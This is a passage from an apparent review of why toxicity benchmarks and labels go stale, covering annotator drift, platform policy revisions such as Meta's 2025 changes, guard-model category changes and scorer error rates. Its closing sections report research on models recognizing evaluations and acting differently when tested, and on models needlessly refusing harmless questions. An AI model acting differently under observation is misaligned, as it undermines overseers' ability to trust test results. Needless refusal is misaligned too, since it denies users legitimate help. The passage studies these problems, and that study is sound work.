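Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that when people agree with one another but not with their own earlier answers, their values may have changed. They expect to see this only over longer periods, after movements such as #MeToo or Black Lives Matter. But the pattern can have other causes. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their second-round scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with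 their own earlier scores. The texts included some on which the two had first disagreed strongly, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second try, so the pattern could have appeared without any change in values.

### Broader ideas of harm

Researchers have looked for slower changes in what people count as harmful by studying how people use words for harm. Vylomova and Haslam, in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, describe Haslam's "concept creep" hypothesis that many psychological concepts of harm have broadened over the past half-century. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) explains that concepts can broaden by spreading to new kinds of harm or by including milder cases.

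Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, found that "harassment" and "trauma" had moved toward more psychological meanings and that "bullying" had expanded to new settings such as workplaces. They also reported that "addiction" had broadened from physical dependence on a substance to include dependence on gaming and the internet. They applied two statistical models, which infer a word's meaning from the words around it, to psychology abstracts from 1980 to 2019.

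This is fairly weak evidence that toxicity labels have aged. Psychologists wrote the abstracts for other psychologists, and "addiction" may have broadened partly because there are now more things to be addicted to. What matters most for toxicity is whether people now object to milder remarks. Studies of whether "anxiety", "depression", "grief", "stress" and "trauma" have come to include milder cases had mixed results, and none of those words is about insults.

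Tolerance can also grow. Sap and colleagues cite research that found increasing acceptance and use of African American English among non-Black people on social media. If annotators have become more familiar with the dialect, they may now accept posts that earlier panels marked as offensive. They may also come to accept slurs that their targets have reclaimed. Together with a lower tolerance for harassment, these changes could leave the overall share of toxic labels about the same while making many individual labels outdated, some too strict and others too lenient.

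Surveys that ask new samples of people the same question over many years could reveal such trends. However, a question about whether offensive speech should be allowed would predict labels only roughly, since people can find a remark offensive and still think it should be legal. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, support for unrestricted speech accounted for only about 16% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts. A survey used to correct old labels would have to ask people to rate actual examples.

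### One standard or a range of opinions

Researchers disagree about what a label should record. Some want annotators to apply one standard under fixed instructions. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) argues that a classifier can't learn accurately from unreliable labels, and that human agreement limits how well anyone can expect it to perform. In a preliminary test for that paper, six annotators rated 469 tweets and agreed very little. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) places hate speech between objective and subjective tasks but says that consistent training data requires some objectivity. The project on posts from Myanmar suggests that training annotators can produce much of this consistency.

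A fixed standard makes it easier to know when labels are out of date. If the written rule hasn't changed, a new team can apply it to the old texts and treat most differences as errors. If the rule has changed, the team knows which texts to check again. But people's norms can still drift while the instructions stay the same, because "rude" and "disrespectful" leave room for interpretation. Regional differences remained after Davani and colleagues supplied a definition, which is evidence of that room for interpretation.

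Others think a dataset should preserve the range of annotators' opinions. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) treats disagreement as a normal result of ambiguity and differing views, since more than one answer can be correct. Sap and colleagues consider majority votes inadequate for toxicity and recommend that researchers record annotators' attitudes and demographics. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) found that traits such as age and personality were also related to how 170 annotators labeled hate speech.

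A dataset can stay useful for longer if it records each annotator's vote and group. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another called a comment toxic. If the groups are equally large, 45% of the population would call it toxic. If the first group later shrinks to 30% of the population, researchers can recalculate the figure as 39% without asking anyone again. This corrects only for changes in the groups' sizes, because it assumes that opinion within each group has stayed the same.

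Using more categories of annotator also requires many more annotators, because three people can't represent the views of a whole ethnic group. The results of Davani and colleagues suggest that people from the same country differ from one another far more than countries do, so more categories would help only if they captured the beliefs that affect the ratings.

Suvarna and colleagues take a position between the two. They criticize datasets that merge everyone's views into one answer, but they still use one answer, the verdict of the group that a post is about. This is reasonable because members of that group are more likely to recognize a coded insult or a friendly use of a slur. But a single verdict hides disagreement within the group, and its members' views can also change.

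Whose judgment the labels should record depends on what the benchmark is for. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is partly a prediction about whether readers will leave a discussion, so it makes sense to record the spread of opinion among likely readers. A company that wants to know whether a model follows its policy needs annotators who apply that policy, even if they disagree with it. In both cases, researchers should keep the individual votes, the dates and the exact instructions, because they can't recover the votes from a majority label.

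## Changes in the rules of platforms and AI developers

Changes in written rules are easier to date than changes in public opinion, because companies publish their rules and often log the changes. Rules can also change suddenly. On January 7, 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some kinds of posts that it had prohibited the day before. A benchmark labeled under the older rules still counts those posts as hateful.

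### How a rule becomes a label

A platform or research team usually turns a rule into labels in four steps:

1. It adopts a general rule, such as a ban on slurs.
2. It writes more detailed guidance, such as a list of the words that count as slurs.
3. Annotators or software apply the guidance to each text.
4. The dataset stores the verdicts, often without the guidance.

A change at either of the first two steps can make a stored verdict wrong. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes such a case in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*. In January 2024 Meta added "tugeges" to its list of slurs, classifying it as an insult to Kenya's Kikuyu people. About a year later, a Facebook user used the word to mock a politician's supporters. Meta's software removed the comment, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal.

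When the Board asked about the word, Meta reviewed it again and found that people now also used it to attack politicians for their politics. In July 2025, Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment. Although its published definition of a slur had not changed, a dataset built from Meta's decisions would have labeled the comment hateful in June and harmless in August.

Labels based on old rules can make a good scorer look bad. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 posts, 300 of which broke the old rules, and the new rules allow 60 of those. A scorer that follows the new rules perfectly flags 240 posts. Graded on the old labels, it appears to miss 20% of the hateful posts, while a scorer that still follows the old rules gets a perfect score.

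### Meta's 2025 revision

Meta renamed its "hate speech" policy "hateful conduct" and shortened the list of things people may not post about a protected group. The table compares the earlier version, last changed in February 2024, with the current text of *Hateful Conduct*.

| Content about a protected group | Earlier version | Version from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation | Banned | Explicitly allowed |
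| Arguments for keeping one gender out of military, police or teaching jobs | Banned | Explicitly allowed |
| "I hate" or "I don't like", followed by the group | Banned | No longer listed |
| "Males are superior to females" | Banned | No longer listed |
| Calling transgender people "it" | Banned | No longer listed |
| Claims that the group spreads the coronavirus | Banned | No longer listed |
| Unsupported claims that the group is inherently less intelligent | Banned | Banned |
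| Slurs, Holocaust denial, comparisons to insects | Banned | Banned |

Content that Meta's public rules no longer list may still be banned. The Independent points out that the public document only summarizes the rules moderators apply, which are much more detailed and usually secret. Outsiders who label posts using the public text may therefore disagree with Meta even when they read it carefully.

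A report covered by JNS blamed Meta's policy change for an increase in antisemitic comments aimed at Jewish members of Congress. Meta replied that all but one of the comments cited as examples would also have been acceptable under the earlier rules. One of the comments called a lawmaker a "moron Jew", which appears to violate the earlier public text, since that banned attacks on people's intelligence based on a protected characteristic.

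In July 2026, Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, told an Australian royal commission that Meta had revised its rules because it wanted people to be able to say on its platforms what they were already saying in Congress and on the news (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*). He said the company had also been removing too much, including posts by Jewish users speaking out against antisemitism. The free-speech group FIRE supported the changes, which closely matched its own recommendations. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation makes mistakes, some of which had censored LGBTQ content. It hoped Meta would loosen its rules evenly, not only on contested topics in American politics.

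Critics objected to the wording as well as the substance. In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, Schneider (2025) noted that Meta had deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote offline violence. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called the revision a tactic to earn favor. The Oversight Board objected to the word "transgenderism" in the new text, saying that rules should use neutral language. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, updated June 2025), Meta promised to consider other wording, but the January 2025 text, including that term, was still in place in late November 2026.

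In a related policy change, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced a simpler definition of groups that provoke violence. Under the new approach, Meta removes content about QAnon and Antifa when it also contains signs of a threat.

### One sentence under three definitions

Take the sentence "I don't like women", posted without any context.

Meta's earlier policy prohibited saying "I don't like" about people of a particular sex, because it treated sex as a protected characteristic and listed "I don't like" as an expression of dismissal. The policy made one exception, for people going through a romantic break-up, so the label could depend on something an annotator can't see.

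The 2025 policy probably allows the sentence. Its list of banned expressions of contempt and disgust has shrunk to those suggesting that a group makes people sick, such as "make me vomit". But in the introduction to the same policy, Meta still says it removes "expressions of contempt or disgust" aimed at protected groups. An annotator working from the introduction could therefore reasonably flag the sentence, even though one working from the list would pass it.

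Jigsaw defines a toxic comment differently, as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Readers would disagree about whether the comment fits that definition, so a middle score seems right, and Meta's revision doesn't change that. Jigsaw's definition doesn't depend on protected groups either, so "I don't like lawyers" calls for the same kind of judgment. Meta's policy never covered that sentence, because it protects occupations only when a post also mentions a protected characteristic.

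A researcher who uses Perspective scores to check whether posts comply with Meta's rules will therefore misjudge some posts under either version of the rules, and the misjudged posts will differ between the two versions.

### Rules at X and YouTube

X has repeatedly changed its rule on deliberately calling transgender people by a former name or the wrong pronouns. It dropped its ban in April 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and brought back a weaker rule in January 2024 under which it would make such posts less visible, according to Engadget's *X reinstates policy against deadnaming and misgendering* (2024). The Free Speech Union notes that between those dates the platform still banned direct attacks on people for their gender identity.

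X's *California Terms of Service Report* describes a further change on March 3, 2024 that limited the new rule to places where local law requires it. X's *Abuse and Harassment* adds that the company must hear from the target before deciding whether a post breaks the rule. An annotator who sees only the post can't label it correctly under this rule, because the correct label depends on the country and on whether the target complained.

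YouTube has both tightened and loosened its rules. In June 2019 it banned videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination or exclusion. A video that only asserted male superiority might not break this rule, though the same claim in a Facebook post was a violation until 2025. In June 2025 the New York Times reported that YouTube had told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest if no more than half of their content broke the rules, up from a quarter. YouTube said its aim was to protect free expression while preventing serious harm. Under this policy, the correct benchmark label for a hateful passage can differ from the correct label for the video it comes from.

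### Why counts of removed posts are hard to compare

Meta acted on 5.8 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook in the last three months of 2024 and on 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. When the commission asked Good for a plausible explanation, Good didn't have one, The Jerusalem Post reports. Meta had narrowed its rules, and it had largely stopped searching for hateful posts automatically and begun to rely on user reports. Either change could help explain the drop, but the totals don't show how much each contributed or whether people were also posting different things.

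The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a better comparison of the two periods by applying the same rules to both, so the revision can't have changed the labels. It collected nearly eight million comments on the Facebook pages of 100 members of Congress from the six months before and after the revision. According to *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, an AI system then searched both periods for comments likely to violate Meta's current policies. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, though this could be partly because lawmakers received more comments, or angrier ones, in the first months of a new administration.

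Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Prevalence is the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts. Both claims could be true, because Meta was describing hateful conduct across its platforms, while the largest increase in the group's report was in threats against 100 politicians. The new rules also applied for almost all of 2025, so a steady figure for that year doesn't show how the new rules compare with the old ones.

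A narrower rule can lower prevalence even if people see the same posts. If 20 of every 100,000 views go to banned posts, and a revised rule allows the posts that received 5 of those views, prevalence falls by a quarter.

The figures can also change when the rule stays the same. In the second half of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. The company also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence, which would be another change in how the samples are scored.

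Removals are a poor substitute for labels in any case. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If this is precision in the usual sense, roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on a protest coalition and a Senate candidate. Posts that stay up are no more reliable as examples of acceptable speech. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (September 2026), the Oversight Board found hate speech against refugees in a video that Meta had decided to leave up.

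### What assistants may say

AI developers set their own rules for what their assistants may write. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It told assistants to avoid content unsuitable for a professional setting, such as erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. The February 2025 version narrowed the rule to erotica and extreme gore, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news and creative contexts. OpenAI presented the revision as a move toward intellectual freedom.

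A later model can look worse on a toxicity benchmark because its developer decided to allow more, and the score alone doesn't show whether the cause was that decision or a failure of training. For example, if a novelist asks for a scene with a foul-mouthed villain, an assistant that writes a good one may be doing what its developer wants, but a toxicity scorer given only the scene will probably give it a high toxicity score.

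In July 2025, xAI instructed its chatbot Grok, in published instructions, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. To interpret a test of Grok from that month, readers would need to know the exact date it was run.

### Changing lists of hazards

The hazard categories that come with guard models change too. The first three versions of Meta's Llama Guard treated hate as follows.

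| Version | Released | Number of categories | Category for hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 6 | Combined with violence |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 11 | S9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | 14 | S10 |

Llama Guard 2 used the code S9 for hate speech, but Llama Guard 3 uses it for weapons of mass destruction and similar weapons. Someone who upgraded and kept counting S9 verdicts as hate speech would have been counting verdicts about weapons.

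The definition of hate also changed. The first version covered text that expresses "hateful sentiments" about people based on characteristics such as race or gender, while the later ones covered text that demeans or dehumanizes them on that basis. "I don't like women" arguably fits the first definition better than the later ones. None of the three lists has a category for ordinary rudeness, so "You are an idiot", a standard example of toxicity, should be classified as safe.

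From version 2 on, Meta based its categories on those of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. The MLCommons trial safety benchmark of April 2024 listed 13 hazards but tested only seven. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, from December 2024, covered 12 hazards and left out elections. Because the two versions test a different mix of hazards, their overall shares of unsafe answers are not comparable. Results for hate alone are a better basis for comparison if the definition and the prompts are the same.

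### Giving the scorer the policy

When a scorer takes its policy from the prompt, as guard models can, the tester can adapt to new rules by replacing the policy text and running the scorer again, without retraining it. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for this purpose.

These models are useful but far from perfect at following policies. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model gave the right verdict on all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got about 46% of items right, and the general model GPT-5 got about 43%. A model can score this low even if it is usually right on each policy. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

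It is less clear how well scorers follow a policy that has changed. The judges that Weng and colleagues tested responded to a more lenient policy, but those in the study by Alloula and colleagues rarely followed a definition that conflicted with their training. Meta's revision creates this kind of conflict, because a model trained to treat contempt for women as hateful must now allow some of it.

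Overall accuracy can hide a scorer's failure to adapt to new rules. If a revision changes the correct verdict on 5% of items, a scorer that ignores the new text and applies the old rules perfectly is still 95% accurate. A more informative test focuses on the items where the two versions disagree, all of which this scorer would get wrong. The test should also include items that both versions ban, because a scorer could do well on posts that Meta newly allows by becoming more lenient about everything.

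The policy text then needs a version identifier, just like the model. A note such as "scored under Meta's hateful conduct policy" doesn't identify which version the scorer received. Researchers should save the exact text they supplied, including any word lists and examples, and record its date. They may also need to record the country. *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (Duong, 2026) describes a change to X's published rules in January 2026 that appeared only in the British version. Researchers who forgot to save a policy may be able to recover it from Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to such documents, but they can't recover the internal guidance that goes with the policy.

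### The law in the background

Legislators have given platforms reasons to measure harmful content even without an agreed definition of it. Hartmann and colleagues link the early demand for tools like Perspective partly to Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which pushed platforms toward automation by requiring them to remove clearly illegal posts.

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. Platforms must also report on the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to assess how likely users are to encounter illegal content. Services that children use must also assess how likely children are to encounter content that is harmful to them, such as abuse based on race or religion. Both laws depend on someone being able to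 measure such content with reasonable accuracy, but neither provides a test set or a scorer.

The laws have already affected what platforms publish. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced that it would report half-yearly instead of quarterly, to match the timing of its reports under the Digital Services Act. One of the reports under the Act (Meta, 2025) counts 1,965 orders from EU authorities to act against illegal content on Facebook, 391 of them for hateful conduct. Legality varies by country and is a separate standard from company policy, so a post that Meta's 2025 revision made acceptable can still be illegal in an EU member state. Meta tells European users how to request a post's removal on that ground.

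## What old toxicity prompts show about current language models

When Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts in 2020, a language model was a program that continued whatever text it received. Most people now use chat assistants, which developers have trained to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Testers can still run the old prompts on these assistants, but a low score no longer means quite the same thing, because it may partly reflect that training.

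### Half-sentences and chat assistants

Given the prompt "My neighbor is such a complete", a model that only continues text will finish the sentence, probably with an insult, because such sentences tend to end that way on the web. A chat assistant may finish it politely, ask what the user wants, or remark that the user sounds frustrated. All three answers get a low toxicity score, but how the assistant reacts to an odd fragment is weak evidence of what it would write for a user who wanted help humiliating that neighbor.

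The original protocol limits each continuation to 20 tokens. That is enough to finish a sentence from a web page, but an assistant can use all 20 on a polite opening. Testers can remove the limit, but then they can't compare their results with those from 2020. If they add "Complete this sentence" to the prompt, they are partly measuring whether the model follows instructions.

Direct requests for abuse are a better test of assistants, but assistants mostly refuse them. In *TriEval* (2026), Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku refused every adversarial toxicity prompt, so those prompts can't rank the models. One prompt asked for a message telling someone that they are worthless. Llama and Mistral both repeated the word "worthless" in their refusals, and each refusal still scored only 0.05 for toxicity, though a refusal that quoted a slur might have scored higher.

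### Reported rates from GPT-2 to GPT-5.6

The published figures use different prompts and measures, so they don't form a single trend. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored HELM's results, five OpenAI models from the GPT-3 era had toxic fractions of 8% to 10% on toxic prompts, while two Cohere models from mid-2022 had 1.8%. Some models therefore had very low rates on these prompts before ChatGPT was released.

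*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It scored the outputs with the Perspective API and reported "expected toxicity", which is a score, not the share of texts that are toxic.

The newest figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the new answers automatically.

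| Models | Input | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2020) | Toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | Prompts with at least one toxic text in 25 tries | 88% |
| Five GPT-3-era OpenAI models (rescored in 2023) | Toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic continuations | 8.3% to 10.1% |
| Two Cohere models (rescored in 2023) | Toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic continuations | 1.8% |
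| Open instruction-tuned models (2026) | About 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | Expected toxicity | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Past ChatGPT conversations | Answers that violate the harassment policy | 0.0086% |

The last rate is less than a thousandth of the highest HELM rate, but differences in the prompts could explain most of the gap. HELM's prompts in this group were chosen because they are toxic, while most ChatGPT users ask about ordinary things. Harassment, as OpenAI's policy defines it, is also not the same thing as toxicity.

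Comparisons within one study are safer. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that toxic prompts still often led language models to produce toxic text, though fine-tuned models did so less often. Non-toxic prompts mostly led to non-toxic text.

### What developers now report

Some developers of open models still use the old datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025), *Apertus* (2025) and *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) all report on ToxiGen, the set of machine-written statements about minorities, but they use it in different ways:

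- For Olmo 3, the developers gave the models ToxiGen prompts and counted how often they avoided a harmful response.
- The Apertus developers had the model classify statements as toxic or harmless, which tests whether it recognizes implicit toxicity and not whether it writes any.
- The PARAM-1 developers had the model respond to ToxiGen prompts and scored its output with ToxiGen's own classifier.

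A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In the Olmo 3 results for 7-billion-parameter instruction models, all nine entries score 100.0. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which used ToxiGen prompts as a stress test, reports toxic output rates of 33.7% to 39.5% for four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. The models differ too, but a gap this wide suggests that the test procedure strongly affects the results.

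Apertus is also the only one of the three with a result on RealToxicityPrompts. Its developers used a subsample of the prompts and replaced the Perspective API with Llama Guard 3, and they warn that the result can't be compared with standard ones.

OpenAI now relies on conversations from its own products to test its models. The company says in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that it introduced these "Production Benchmarks" because its earlier tests had become "relatively saturated", and it gives the same reason in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The saturated tests were OpenAI's own "Standard" evaluations, so this doesn't explain why OpenAI left out RealToxicityPrompts, though the same reasoning could apply to it.

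The new benchmarks are also biased, in favor of newer models, because OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1% of conversations, but on different ones. A test set made from the old model's failures will make the new model look far better. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It expects older models to do worse on those tests because the attacks were designed to defeat those models.

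OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier system cards generally can't be compared with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. For GPT-5.6, it merged the hate and harassment categories into one evaluation, which ended the separate series of scores for each.

Other large developers also organize their reports around broader risks. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) groups its safety tests under abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. Kini and colleagues list toxicity as "not evaluated" in the reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, but say that both include safety tests. This partly reflects different terminology, since OpenAI's results for harassment and hateful language overlap with toxicity.

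Readers can rarely compare companies. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and audited the public evidence on ten models. They found no safety protocol that developers applied consistently across the leading models. Companies differed, for example, in the judges they used and in how many attempts they allowed an attacker.

### Scorer errors at low rates

A scorer that worked well enough for GPT-2 may be nearly useless for a current assistant, even if nobody has changed it. Let *p* be the true share of toxic outputs, *s* the share of those that the scorer catches, and *f* the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The rate that the scorer reports is

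reported rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

The table uses a scorer that catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| True share of toxic outputs | Reported rate | Share of flagged outputs that are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 93% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 100% |

The scorer's mistakes hardly matter when the true rate is 10%, roughly that of the GPT-3-era models on toxic prompts, but they account for almost all of the reported rate when the true rate is 0.1%. If a developer halved that true rate to 0.05%, the reported rate would fall only from 1.08% to 1.04%. The developer would need about a million outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

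False positives can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A never writes anything toxic but often discusses religion and ethnicity, so the scorer wrongly flags 1.2% of its outputs. Model B writes toxic text 0.1% of the time, and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of its other outputs. A's reported toxicity rate is 1.2% and B's is 1.1%, so A looks more toxic even though only B writes toxic text.

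In principle, a tester can correct for the errors by solving the formula for *p*:

*p* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Correcting the reported rate for false alarms works only if the tester knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. With a reported rate of 1.08% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rate is 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate were really 0.9%, the true rate would be 0.23%. If it were 1.1%, the formula would give a negative number. An easier remedy is to have people read the flagged outputs, about 108 texts in a run of 10,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the toxic outputs the scorer missed.

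The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's estimate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers. That count includes false alarms, so the labeling system can't have wrongly flagged more than about 9 in 100,000 harmless answers, far below the 1% in the example. But even 5 false alarms per 100,000 would be more than half of the reported violations. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behavior. It compares the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5 that went through the same process, so errors that affect both models equally largely cancel out.

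A result of zero is also uncertain. If a model's true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no toxic output in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Zero toxic outputs in 1,000 trials is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the scorer catches only 80% of toxic outputs, the limit rises to about 0.37%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and 25 answers to each of 40 prompts are weaker evidence than one answer to each of 1,000 prompts. A model with a violation rate of 8.6 per 100,000 answers would produce no violations in 92% of 1,000-answer tests.

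### What the old prompts miss

Each item in RealToxicityPrompts is a short English fragment with no surrounding conversation and no instructions about how to behave, so the benchmark cannot detect many of the ways an assistant can go wrong.

The prompt fragments are a poor test of implicit hate, which the Perspective API often misses. ToxiGen partly fills this gap with more than 270,000 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. Results in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* suggest that some instruction-tuned models readily continue implicitly hateful text.

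One-line prompts also can't test how a model handles a long conversation. OpenAI says its own tests are typically very long conversations whose earlier turns already contain bad behavior from past models. On these tests, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment and hateful language. In the GPT-6 Astra tests on self-harm and violence, often no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation.

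Most toxicity datasets are in English or translated from English, which is why Jain and colleagues built PolygloToxicityPrompts. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes this dataset and ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots. Classifiers trained on older collections of harmful content did poorly on ToxicChat, so moving to more realistic prompts may also require a new classifier to score toxicity.

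Chat assistants also follow system prompts, which are standing instructions that a company sets. Kini and colleagues compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with versions that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. They ran the toxicity test with a neutral system prompt and again with one that prohibited toxic content. They also measured how often the models refused harmless questions about whether an action was wrong.

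| Type of model | Expected toxicity, neutral system prompt | Expected toxicity, toxic content prohibited | Harmless ethics questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, no extra training | 17.7% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| Distilled from a stronger reasoning model | 20.3% | 13.8% | 32.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 20.9% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned on written-out reasoning | 41.9% | 40.9% | 82.7% |

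Adding one instruction lowered the ordinary models' toxicity by about a quarter. Companies often add instructions in the same way to give an assistant a persona, such as a sarcastic game character, and a toxicity score measured with a neutral prompt may not hold for that character.

The last column shows needless refusals, which a toxicity score doesn't measure. A model that declined every request would look perfectly safe on RealToxicityPrompts but be useless to its users. More refusals also didn't always mean less toxicity, since the models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning scored worst on both. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, so a model can't improve its position just by refusing more.

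### Whether models recognize the test

If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, its score is poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Old public tests may be the easiest to detect.

Researchers can check whether a model recognizes a test by using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The probes distinguished test prompts from real use and correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests.

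Models rarely say that they recognize a test, however. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found the same internal distinction in six open models, with an AUC above 0.7 for the best probe in each. But when the models took an honesty test, at least 94% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it suspected a test. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the model mentioned a test. Counting such remarks could therefore miss many cases of recognition. The probes may also be detecting something other than recognition, since for most of the models, random directions in the same internal activity predicted the remarks about as well.

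*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar et al., 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and instruction tuning improved the results more than size did. Some models were reacting only to the format. When test and real-use prompts both came in a mix of test-like and casual formats, Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance.

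A model could learn to treat RealToxicityPrompts as a test from the format alone, without having memorized any of the prompts. Each prompt is half a sentence from a web page, and few real users send an assistant only that.

The evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is harder to interpret. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) collected 500 answers to each of 52 prompts. The refusal rate was 63.3% when the model had mentioned being tested and 36.3% when it hadn't. The overall rate was 46.3%, so test awareness might have added up to ten percentage points. But a blatantly harmful request makes a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse, so there would be a gap even if suspicion had no effect.

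The same paper has better evidence from an experiment that kept the prompts the same. The researchers took answers that didn't mention a test, 42.3% of which were refusals, inserted a statement of test awareness, and had the model continue from there. Every version of the statement raised the refusal rate. This shows that such statements can cause refusals, but not how often they do when the model produces them on its own.

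*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often models mention a test at different stages of training, using 444 harmful requests from five public safety benchmarks. Only about 1.2% of the base model's chains of thought mentioned a test. The first stage of instruction training raised the rate sharply, probably because the training examples contained such remarks, which appeared in 21% of the responses in a sample of the safety examples. A later stage of reinforcement learning raised the rate by about half on average. Bare harmful requests triggered far more of these remarks than the realistic, detailed prompts of the Fortress benchmark. Among answers to the same Fortress prompt, the link between mentioning a test and refusing varied widely over training but seemed to grow during reinforcement learning.

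Nayan and colleagues also varied the framing of harmful requests to 35 models. With no framing, the models complied 18.0% of the time. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt told them that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it told them that the situation was real. The models may have become more cautious whenever the prompt stressed that the answer mattered, rather than only when they knew about a test. In a separate experiment, one model refused less often when a task was hypothetical, so a model that thinks a test situation is unreal could look more dangerous than it is. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* also found that the effect of test awareness varied by model.

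Most of this research used requests for dangerous help or questions about honesty, so it doesn't show how much recognizing a prompt lowers a model's toxicity score. It is still a reason to distrust very good results on prompts that have been public since 2020. One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that prompts from recent private conversations should be harder to recognize, but outsiders can't check the results.

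### Reasons to keep the old tests

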